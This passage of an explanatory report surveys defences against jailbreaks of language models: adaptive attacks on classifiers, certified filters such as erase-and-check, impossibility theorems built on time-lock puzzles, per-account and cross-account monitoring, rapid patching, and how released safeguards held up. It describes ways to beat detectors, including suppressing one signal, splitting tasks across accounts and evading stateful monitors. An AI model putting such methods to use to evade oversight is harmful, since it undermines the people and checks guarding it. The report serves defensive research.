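Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They do not consider a defence secure if it falls after a few days of computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets and will not spend more than an attack is worth to them. On this view, a defence only has to make attacks too expensive for such attackers. Companies that host their models can also close attackers' accounts, which most laboratory tests ignore.

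This is a fair objection to treating every successful attack as proof that a defence is worthless. It applies less to the defences in the agent tests, because the search there was limited to 800 queries and the median successful search needed only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. If a company closed an account after ten flagged messages and every query was flagged, PIGuard would raise the number of accounts needed for a typical successful attack on Gemini from two to five.

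Bans would matter much more alongside a classifier that is already hard to beat. Red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final system and found one vulnerability. Even if only one in 100 of those queries had been flagged, the same rule would have closed 198 accounts. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, however.

Making each attempt less reliable is a weak defence if the attacker can easily retry. Cutting the success rate per attempt from 20% to 5% raises the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from 14 to 59. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore recommends that designers report how many payloads an attacker can break within a stated budget, as well as the success rate per attempt. Making 59 attempts is little trouble for an automated attacker on an unmonitored service, but on a monitored one, that many suspicious messages could easily lead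 to a ban.

Defenders also have to consider the attack that needs the least computation, since attackers can choose their method. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with a version trained further for safety. For an attack that uses a language model to refine its prompts, the training raised the computation needed to succeed on half the requests by 43%. For ready-made templates, which needed the least computation of the three attacks tested, the increase was only 16%. After the training, an attack that uses the model's own weights succeeded within ten steps 67% of the time, up from 36%.

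Reuse further weakens the argument that a defence helps by making attacks take more effort, because only the person who finds a universal wrapper has to do the search. A difficult search still reduces the number of people who can find one, but the developer also has to notice the wrapper and block it before it spreads.

### When extra layers help

Developers combine defences because no single one is best against every attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including one that covered 19 attacks and 9 defences, had not systematically tested combinations.

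Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their safeguards together as well as separately. Without the guard model, the other six together let 57% of attacks through, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. In the separate tests, 47% of payloads beat all six, which suggested that the combination would let through the same share. None of the four pairs tested blocked more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone. Adding all six to the guard model lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

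Most of the seven safeguards did almost nothing against adaptive attacks. When the researchers gave each one the same 800 attack prompts, four left the unprotected model's answer unchanged on at least 96% of them. Yet all seven together refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts used to test for excessive caution.

The rule for combining signals matters too. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, with independent errors.

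| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either detector flags | 99% | 2% |
| Block only if both flag | 81% | 0.01% |

JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both a toxic signal and a jailbreak signal. This reduces false alarms, but an adaptive attacker has to suppress only one of the two. Derya and Sunar beat JBShield by keeping the toxic signal below the threshold while the jailbreak signal stayed active.

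Layering defences should help most when a change that gets an attack past one defence makes it easier for another to detect, or spoils the model's answer. For example, scrambled text may get past a guard model, but a filter for improbable text will catch it. Two classifiers that both wrongly treat indirect wording as a sign of safety have the same weakness, even if one uses text and the other uses activations.

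Derya and Sunar designed a replacement for JBShield that forces an attacker to pursue two conflicting goals. Their detector checks several layers of the guarded model, so an attack has to suppress the model's refusal while keeping the activations similar to those for harmless prompts. Their best adaptive attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. But they ran this test on their own defence, as had most researchers whose image defences were broken in 2020.

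Another approach is to limit what an attack can achieve. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) independently tested Progent, which restricts the actions an AI agent may take. Attack success was 4.2% before the attack adapted to the defence and 2.6% afterwards. An adaptive attacker could always fall back on the original attack, so the lower figure suggests either chance or a weak adaptation. The sample was also very small (n = 3). Such limits can stop an agent from sending a file or deleting a record, but they do not help when the text of the answer is itself harmful.

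## Can a filter be proved safe against every wrapper?

Tests of a defence, even adaptive ones, cover only the attacks that somebody tries. A certificate for a payload p is a mathematical guarantee that a filter blocks every message in a defined set A(p), including messages nobody has thought of. This set contains all the messages that an attacker may make from p. The certificate's practical value depends on what share of real attacks fall inside the set.

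### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) obtained such a guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary safety classifier as its base filter. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to d tokens to the end of a payload. The procedure runs the base filter on the whole message and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. It blocks the message if the base filter flags any of these texts.

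The proof is short. Suppose the base filter flags the payload p on its own, and the attacker sends p followed by at most d extra tokens. At some point the procedure deletes exactly the extra tokens, which leaves p. The base filter flags p, so the procedure blocks the message. For any collection of payloads, therefore,

share of attacked payloads blocked ≥ share of bare payloads that the base filter flags.

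The proof holds whether the addition is universal or tailored to one payload, and however the attacker found it. It covers every possible addition of 20 tokens, of which there are more than 10⁸⁹ with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues only had to run the base filter on unaltered payloads to get a figure for the guarantee. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of the 520 payloads in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the task, flagged all 120 payloads that it had not seen in training. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 2.5% of similar payloads, and AdvBench's many near-duplicates probably made the test easier. Without the procedure, computed additions of 20 tokens got every payload past DistilBERT.

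A single flag blocks a message because the guarantee covers only the error of letting a harmful message pass. A majority vote over the same shortened texts could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens. Kumar and colleagues assume that nobody would want to make a harmless message look harmful, but Shi and colleagues did this with altered images. Erase-and-check would make such sabotage easier, since one flagged fragment blocks the whole message.

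### What the guarantee costs

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they can go anywhere in a message of n tokens, the procedure has to try every way of deleting up to d of them:

number of checks = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. For 33 tokens and up to three deletions, this is 1 + 33 + 528 + 5,456 = 6,018.

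False alarms also increase with the number of checks, because each check is another chance to flag a harmless message. If each check has a false alarm rate q and the errors are independent, the combined rate for m checks is 1 − (1 − q)^m. The last column of the table assumes a q of 0.1%.

| Additions covered, in a 33-token message | Checks | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2.1% |
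| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 471 | 38% |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 6,018 | 99.8% |

Anthropic's latest published system has a refusal rate of 0.05%. To keep the total false alarm rate at that level, each of the 21 independent checks in the first row could have a false alarm rate of only about 0.0024%.

In practice, the checks are not independent because the shortened texts are nearly identical, and Kumar and colleagues saw far fewer false alarms. Their DistilBERT filter wrongly blocked two of 120 harmless prompts when the procedure deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens, and one of 120 when it deleted up to six separate tokens. They had trained it on shortened harmless prompts so that it would not mistake fragments for threats. But the 120 test prompts were easy, such as questions about supply and demand. The filter is more likely to wrongly block questions close to the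 forbidden subject, because deleting a word can reverse their meaning. For example, deleting "never" from the student's question about why she should never mix bleach with ammonia turns it into a question about why she should mix them.

Checking a prompt with up to six separate deletions took 28 seconds on average, although the prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. That sample would include the exact payload only about 30% of the time, yet this version caught over 90% of attacked payloads, so deleting part of an addition is often enough for the filter to catch the payload. However, the team computed these attacks against the base filter alone, and an attacker who knew about the random checks might do better.

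### What the certificate leaves out

The proof works only if deleting tokens can restore the original payload, which is impossible if an attacker has reworded or encoded it. The proof also does not cover payloads that the base filter misses without any wrapper, and Qwen3Guard missed most of Karne's indirectly worded requests.

Long wrappers are a problem even when they leave the payload intact. Many jailbreaks put text before and after the request, so the procedure has to delete two blocks at once. For a 500-token message with blocks of up to 300 tokens, it has to run about 2.5 billion checks.

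### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Later work extends the set of attacks or relaxes the guarantee. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, cover attackers who replace tokens as well as those who add them. Their system deletes random tokens from many copies of a message and combines the results. If it keeps k of the n tokens and the attacker controls r of them, the chance that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens is

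C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

If the system keeps 20 of 100 tokens, for example, this chance is 32% when the attacker controls five tokens, but less than one in ten million when the attacker controls 50. Such a certificate is therefore most useful against small changes, but a wrapper can easily be longer than its payload. On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured on known attacks and is not a certified limit.

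The original guarantee for voting over altered copies assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that the attack fails with at least a stated probability once that many characters change. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from measurements of two known attack methods, so a wrapper that better withstands such changes could break the assumption. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certified guarantees to conversations with several turns.

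Formal methods can also prove that a filter has gaps. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) represents each text as a list of numbers and defines regions of harmful content as boxes, which set a range for each number. It then uses a solver to look for a point in the box that the classifier would pass. The solver found such points in every box tested, for all three toxic-language classifiers the researchers had trained. Some points in a box don't correspond to any actual text, so these gaps may not be usable attacks, but they make it impossible to prove that the classifier blocks everything in the box.

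### Harmful answers from harmless parts

A certificate for single messages cannot prevent every misuse, even if the filter judges each message correctly. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful that the filter never checks.

The paper acknowledges that the argument has practical limits. The user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that outputs only single letters gives its user the parts of every harmful text, but a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to assemble.

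Glukhov and colleagues also argue that an output filter cannot reliably recognise encoded answers. If the model can apply any reversible code and the user may know how to undo it, any harmless-looking answer could encode a harmful one. A filter that let no harmful answer through would then have to block everything. The argument applies to filters that see only the output, whereas an exchange classifier also sees the instructions that set up the code.

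A different kind of guarantee limits how much an attacker learns. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measure the leak by the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after talking to the model:

leak = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

With natural logarithms, an attacker who goes from 25% to 90% confidence gains 1.15, while one who goes from 25% to 30% gains 0.05. The paper describes a mechanism that randomly withholds answers to keep the expected leak below a chosen limit for a limited number of queries. It withholds answers more often when they could reveal more in the worst case. The team proves that any such guarantee makes the model less useful, because the same facts serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

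### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. It assumes an untrusted model, a varied supply of innocent prompts, and a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter must pass innocent prompts, runs much faster than the model, and cannot inspect the model's internals while in use.

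According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied supply of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of malicious prompts that a weak filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. The model gives harmful answers to the malicious prompts but behaves normally on nearly all innocent ones. The filter therefore has to let the malicious prompts through or block innocent ones too.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little time to create but a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes p and q. (Here p is a prime, not a payload.) The solution is

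r^(2^t) mod n.

Anyone who knows p and q can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver who doesn't know them has to do ten squarings. The puzzle's creator divides 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16, which is the same answer. With very large primes and a large t, the creator does vastly less work than the solver.

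In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The guarded model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. This is an idealised version of how some real disguises get past a classifier, which happens because the model understands them better than the classifier does.

A second theorem covers filters that see both the prompt and the answer, even if they have more computing time than the model. It needs the further assumption that neither the filter nor the model can compute how harmful an answer is. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this assumption is needed because any way of computing harmfulness would itself be a filter. The theorem may apply to a business plan whose harmful effects appear only later, which is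 one of Ball and colleagues' examples. It is much less relevant to weapon instructions, because an attacker must be able to read them and an expert would recognise them.

Two further results do not require the filter to be weaker than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public encryption key. They matter mainly for models that somebody has deliberately sabotaged.

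### Do the assumptions still hold?

The main theorem assumes that nobody can solve the squaring puzzle quickly. An attacker who could factor n would have the creator's shortcut, so the puzzle is no safer than factoring. The assumption also requires that no other shortcut exists, which nobody has proved.

Recent events have made this assumption less certain. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. Two days earlier, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that relies on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers. There is therefore no public evidence that the puzzle has been broken, but outsiders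 cannot rule out that the undisclosed weaknesses affect it. A large enough quantum computer would break it in any case.

Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which they expect to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an expert panel reviewed Anthropic's recent papers on lattices and found no new way for conventional computers to break widely used lattice cryptography. The one new quantum attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. But Ball and colleagues have not shown that their theorem works with lattice puzzles. Their proof requires puzzles that look like random data, and they leave open whether other kinds can meet that condition.

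If somebody broke the squaring puzzle, the theorem's proof would no longer hold, but filters would not become any safer. The two results about cooperating models are less vulnerable to such a break because they require only that some secure form of encryption exists.

### What the theorems mean for real classifiers

The main theorem rules out a single method for building a fast, protective prompt filter for every model. It does not show that every model has undetectable malicious prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions inside them. An attacker would have to explain the puzzle to an ordinary model, and a classifier could flag the explanation. The team replies that contrived weaknesses have often foreshadowed real ones, such as the flaw that let thieves steal more than $60 million from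 a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show how often such weaknesses matter in practice.

Many current designs also fall outside the theorem's conditions. The formal version covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. A classifier that always uses 1% of the guarded model's running time does not meet that condition. Anthropic's first prototype used the same model as classifier and guarded model, and its linear probes read the guarded model's activations, which filters covered by the theorem cannot do.

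The theorem also does not estimate how hard it is to find a wrapper for a released model. Erase-and-check is compatible with the theorem because its certificate covers a limited set of additions, while the theorem concerns all possible prompts.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe, so developers have to build judgement into the model itself. But the practical evidence so far favours external filters. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than the guarded model's own safety training did.

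## What can be done beyond judging one exchange at a time?

A classifier that judges each exchange separately doesn't take an attacker's earlier failures into account. But finding a universal wrapper usually takes many failed attempts, and the company running the classifier can record every attempt the classifier flags. The company can also see the score behind each verdict, which the attacker normally cannot.

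In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its automated search had found universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, calls for monitoring across batches of traffic because the search triggered many flags. The search took hundreds of thousands of queries, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, and ran on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, that many flags would probably have led to bans. The result therefore shows that classifiers judging single exchanges can fail, but the search did not test them together with account enforcement.

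### Counting flags on each account

The simplest form of monitoring counts how often the classifier flags each account. If it flags a share r of a user's exchanges, independently of one another, then a user with n exchanges can expect λ = r × n flags. The chance of k or more is approximately

1 − Σ e^(−λ) × λ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

If 0.05% of an honest user's exchanges are flagged, the user would get 0.5 flags on average over 1,000 exchanges. Ten or more flags would occur by chance less than once in a billion cases. An attacker might have 5% of their exchanges flagged, and would reach ten flags after about 200 exchanges. A rule that suspends accounts at ten flags therefore seems almost free of mistakes.

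The weak point is the assumption that all honest users are flagged at the same rate. Biologists, like the chemists discussed earlier, may be flagged many times more often than most honest users.

| Share of a user's exchanges flagged | Expected flags in 1,000 exchanges | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | about 1 in 6 billion |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 54% |
| 5% | 50 | almost certain |

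Suppose a service has 10 million users with 1,000 exchanges each. These users include 100 attackers and 10,000 biologists who have 1% of their exchanges flagged. The rule would suspend all the attackers but also about 5,400 biologists, so 98% of the suspended accounts would belong to innocent people. Flags also come in bursts, because one long conversation about a toxin can produce several. Counting conversations or days with a flag, instead of individual flags, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

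A high count is therefore a better reason to examine an account than to close it. SC Media reports that OpenAI enforces its rules with both automated and human review, and considers how severe the activity is and whether it is repeated.

Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. If a search produces 60,000 flags and the company closes each account at its tenth flag, the attacker needs 6,000 accounts. At hypothetical prices of $1 and $50 per account, that adds $6,000 and $300,000 to the cost of the attack, respectively. The effectiveness of counting flags therefore depends on how well the company controls who can open an account.

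### Recognising a series of related queries

Counting flags misses the attempts that a classifier passes, which also help an attacker learn where the limit is. Researchers studying image classifiers instead looked for similarity between successive queries, because an attacker's queries tend to resemble each other. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) kept an encoded copy of each image that an account submitted. They measured each new image's average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones, and treated a small distance as a sign of an attack. They set the distance threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

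Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the first triggered 288 detections on average and the second 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is roughly the maximum rate for a method that needs 50 earlier images for each detection. If every detection closes an account, the attacker loses hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce a single altered image. Attempts to disguise the second attack's queries still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

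But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later adapted attacks to four such defences, including some that compare queries across all accounts, and raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). One difficulty is that attackers can learn something about the detector from every visible rejection. Chen and colleagues had suggested banning an account only after a random number of further queries, which makes it harder to work out what triggered the ban.

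There is also a mathematical limit. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that such a detector cannot catch widely spaced queries without also flagging harmless ones. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and flags two queries that round to the same one. If the attacker's variations have a standard deviation of β, then in one dimension

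detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 × (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most about 95% of the variations when β is 0.25, but only 38% when β is 1.

Harmless queries can resemble each other too, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. The paper also describes a method that ignores similarity and flags accounts with many queries near the classifier's decision boundary. A company could apply this to text, since it knows which requests scored just below the threshold. But a biologist's requests may often fall in that range, so the method would need the same allowance for specialists that a flag count needs.

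### Monitoring text across conversations

With language models, researchers have mostly studied attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (guessing scores 0.5). With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller, specially trained guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

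Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless messages soon push harmful ones out of a list of recent prompts. But large amounts of harmless traffic still weakened the monitor. If 2% of a user's 10,000 harmless prompts get high suspicion scores, those 200 prompts can displace harmful ones from the 30 places. The method also assumes the company can trace all of a user's queries to one stable identity.

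A second system, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption and groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and assigns it to the nearest groups of earlier requests. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block. About 99% of traffic never needs this last step, so it is barely delayed.

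The team hid cyberattacks, each split over several accounts, among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, with each blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. That is a real improvement, but a company could hardly block that many when Anthropic's final system refuses 0.05% of traffic. The system's advantage over the ordinary monitor also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and harmful traffic is probably much rarer on a real service than in this test.

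Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the system attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which was unplanned, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack even when they switched identities. This result matters most for universal wrappers. A universal wrapper should be especially easy for this kind of monitoring to catch, since its text stays the same whatever the payload. The more people use it, the more copies the company can compare. The red-teamers also found ways to keep related requests in separate groups, which led the team to compare each request with several groups instead of one. Brown and colleagues (2026) accept that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

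### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, but not all of them identify the person using the account. When OpenAI introduced an ID check for access to some models in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations, not their individual users. Hundreds of people may therefore share a company's verified account.

Trusted access uses identity differently, by giving vetted users a less restrictive service. OpenAI has two such tiers for cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue, open to individuals and organisations, reduces refusals on some models for work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations, covers authorised security testing and is the only tier with reduced refusals on the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Users must turn on the relaxed setting, may not offer it to their own customers, and still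 face some safeguards.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI offers one specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, only to vetted organisations, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

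These schemes are partly a response to false alarms. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Moving specialists to another tier also makes flags on ordinary accounts more informative. If 90% of the biologists in the earlier example moved, the ten-flag rule would wrongly catch about 540 people instead of 5,400.

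The drawback is that outsiders have a reason to steal a trusted account, and insiders may misuse one. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members of the cybersecurity programme have had to sign in with a physical security key since September 2026, in addition to passing a government ID check. Even so, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

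Rate limits also depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same user. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a search of 600,000 queries would take one account 600 days, but 100 accounts could finish it in six.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Counting an account's flags requires storing only one number, but comparing conversations requires storing them, or at least an encoded version. Investigating a suspicious account usually requires reading what its user wrote. Many businesses pay for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or answers, so both kinds of monitoring conflict with those terms.

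Anthropic prioritized monitoring when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company reversed the policy within three months, after businesses objected.

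OpenAI is trying to avoid the conflict between monitoring for misuse and zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined signal. Customers who want both zero data retention and OpenAI's most specialised cybersecurity model must now set it up. OpenAI has not shown how many attacks the system catches compared with monitoring that keeps the full text. The signal may also give a reviewer too little evidence to tell an attacker from a legitimate biologist.

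### Retraining after a new attack

Once monitoring has revealed a wrapper, the company has to block it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this quickly enough that a classifier would not have to resist every attack from the start. In their method, a language model writes about 1,000 imitations of one successful attack, using other payloads. Developers then retrain the input classifier on these imitations and ordinary conversations, and adjust its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

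The team tested this on three guarded models with six kinds of attack. Retraining after one example of each kind cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of variants the classifier had not seen more than 15-fold. The average success rate across both sets was 1.3% when the retraining included the imitations, compared with 12% when it used only the original examples. A filter that searched for fixed text patterns also did well on repeated attacks, but much less well on variants.

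These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so nobody searched for an attack against the retrained classifier. The payloads came from AdvBench, whose many near-duplicates make it easier to generalise from one request to another. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hardest part if the classifier let it through.

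Anthropic later applied a similar idea before release. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Rapid Response*, augmented their classifiers' training data. Retraining after release is then needed only for attacks that the augmented data didn't prepare the classifiers to catch.

The speed of a patch matters because an attacker can quickly recover the cost of building a reusable attack. In the earlier cost example, a universal jailbreak became cheaper than separate attacks at the eleventh answer. An attacker who draws 20 answers a day would reach that point in just over half a day, so a patch that takes a week would come too late to remove the saving. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits harms that require long use of a jailbreak but is inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage.

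### Bounties, and what a patch closes

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report attacks, which can reveal a wrapper before anyone misuses it. They help most when the people who report attacks search the same way attackers do. That is not always the case, since the universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's two-stage system came from experts outside its bounty programme. Anthropic confirmed that the Institute's automated attack would have met the programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

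A report usually contains one working wrapper, and blocking that exact text is easy. It is harder to tell whether a patch also blocks the wrapper's whole class of attacks, but testing with variants helps. In Peng and colleagues' tests, among attacks that had worked before retraining, variants were about 16 times as likely to still work afterward as attacks of the same kind.

Even testing with variants of an attack may miss the underlying weakness. The Institute warns that its method is not a "one-off, patchable attack", because anyone able to run the search can repeat it against the improved classifier. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures. To check whether these work, testers would have to repeat the search against the patched system, with normal account enforcement switched on, and compare how many queries and accounts it needs. If these numbers hardly change, the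 patch has blocked only one instance of the attack.

### Wrappers developed on another system

All of this monitoring depends on the company seeing the attacker's failed attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot detect attacks developed entirely on another model, since the first query the target receives may be the finished attack.

The company has some chance to notice an attacker because prepared wrappers don't always work on a new target. Suppose one in ten of an attacker's wrappers works, independently of the others, and every failure produces a flag. The attacker can expect nine flags before the first success, far fewer than a direct search would produce. Under the ten-flag rule, a single account would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding a working wrapper before it was closed.

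After an exchange ends, the company can look for text that recurs across conversations, or review answers offline with slower and more capable models than it could run on live traffic. Either method can lead to a patch, but only after the attacker has received at least one answer.

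## How have the safeguards of released models held up, and what followed when they failed?

Developers now protect their leading models with several safeguards at once, including trained refusals, classifiers, account monitoring and patches. The UK AI Security Institute has tested such combinations for over two years, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had attacked. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model of similar ability.

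### From minutes to hours

These attacks became harder to find. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with an already public attack. Breaking the newer one required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The Institute measured each of the two systems only once, and the 10-minute result mainly shows how quickly an expert can find and apply a known attack. A developer who had blocked that one attack might have raised the time to hours without improving anything else. Davies, whose team did the work, calls time a rough measure and says the team is working on better ones.

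Progress also varied widely between companies and subjects. The table shows the approximate times that Davies and the Institute report for finding a universal jailbreak.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Subject of the requests, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
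| Provider, latest models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Safeguards are stronger for some subjects than others partly because companies focus their effort unevenly, and some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse. The Institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because strict blocking there inconveniences fewer people. A report that a new model is "easy to jailbreak" and its developer's claim of strong safeguards can therefore both be true if they concern different subjects.

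More capable models were hardly more resistant to attack. In data from a public contest that the Institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, scores on the GPQA science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment in defences. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

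OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, also show that more capable models are not automatically better at refusing harmful requests. Without the surrounding classifiers, the model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology test prompts, compared with 95.8% for its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5. The newer model also wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless prompts, down from 8.3%, so the small loss of safety may be a side effect of making it more helpful.

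Tests in 2026 continued to find large differences between companies. The Decoder reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. By contrast, *Security Stress Test* (2026), by FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, which still worked unchanged.

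### Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small group of trusted security partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), company staff, outside firms and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after the launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

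A report by researchers at Amazon had much greater consequences. They had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

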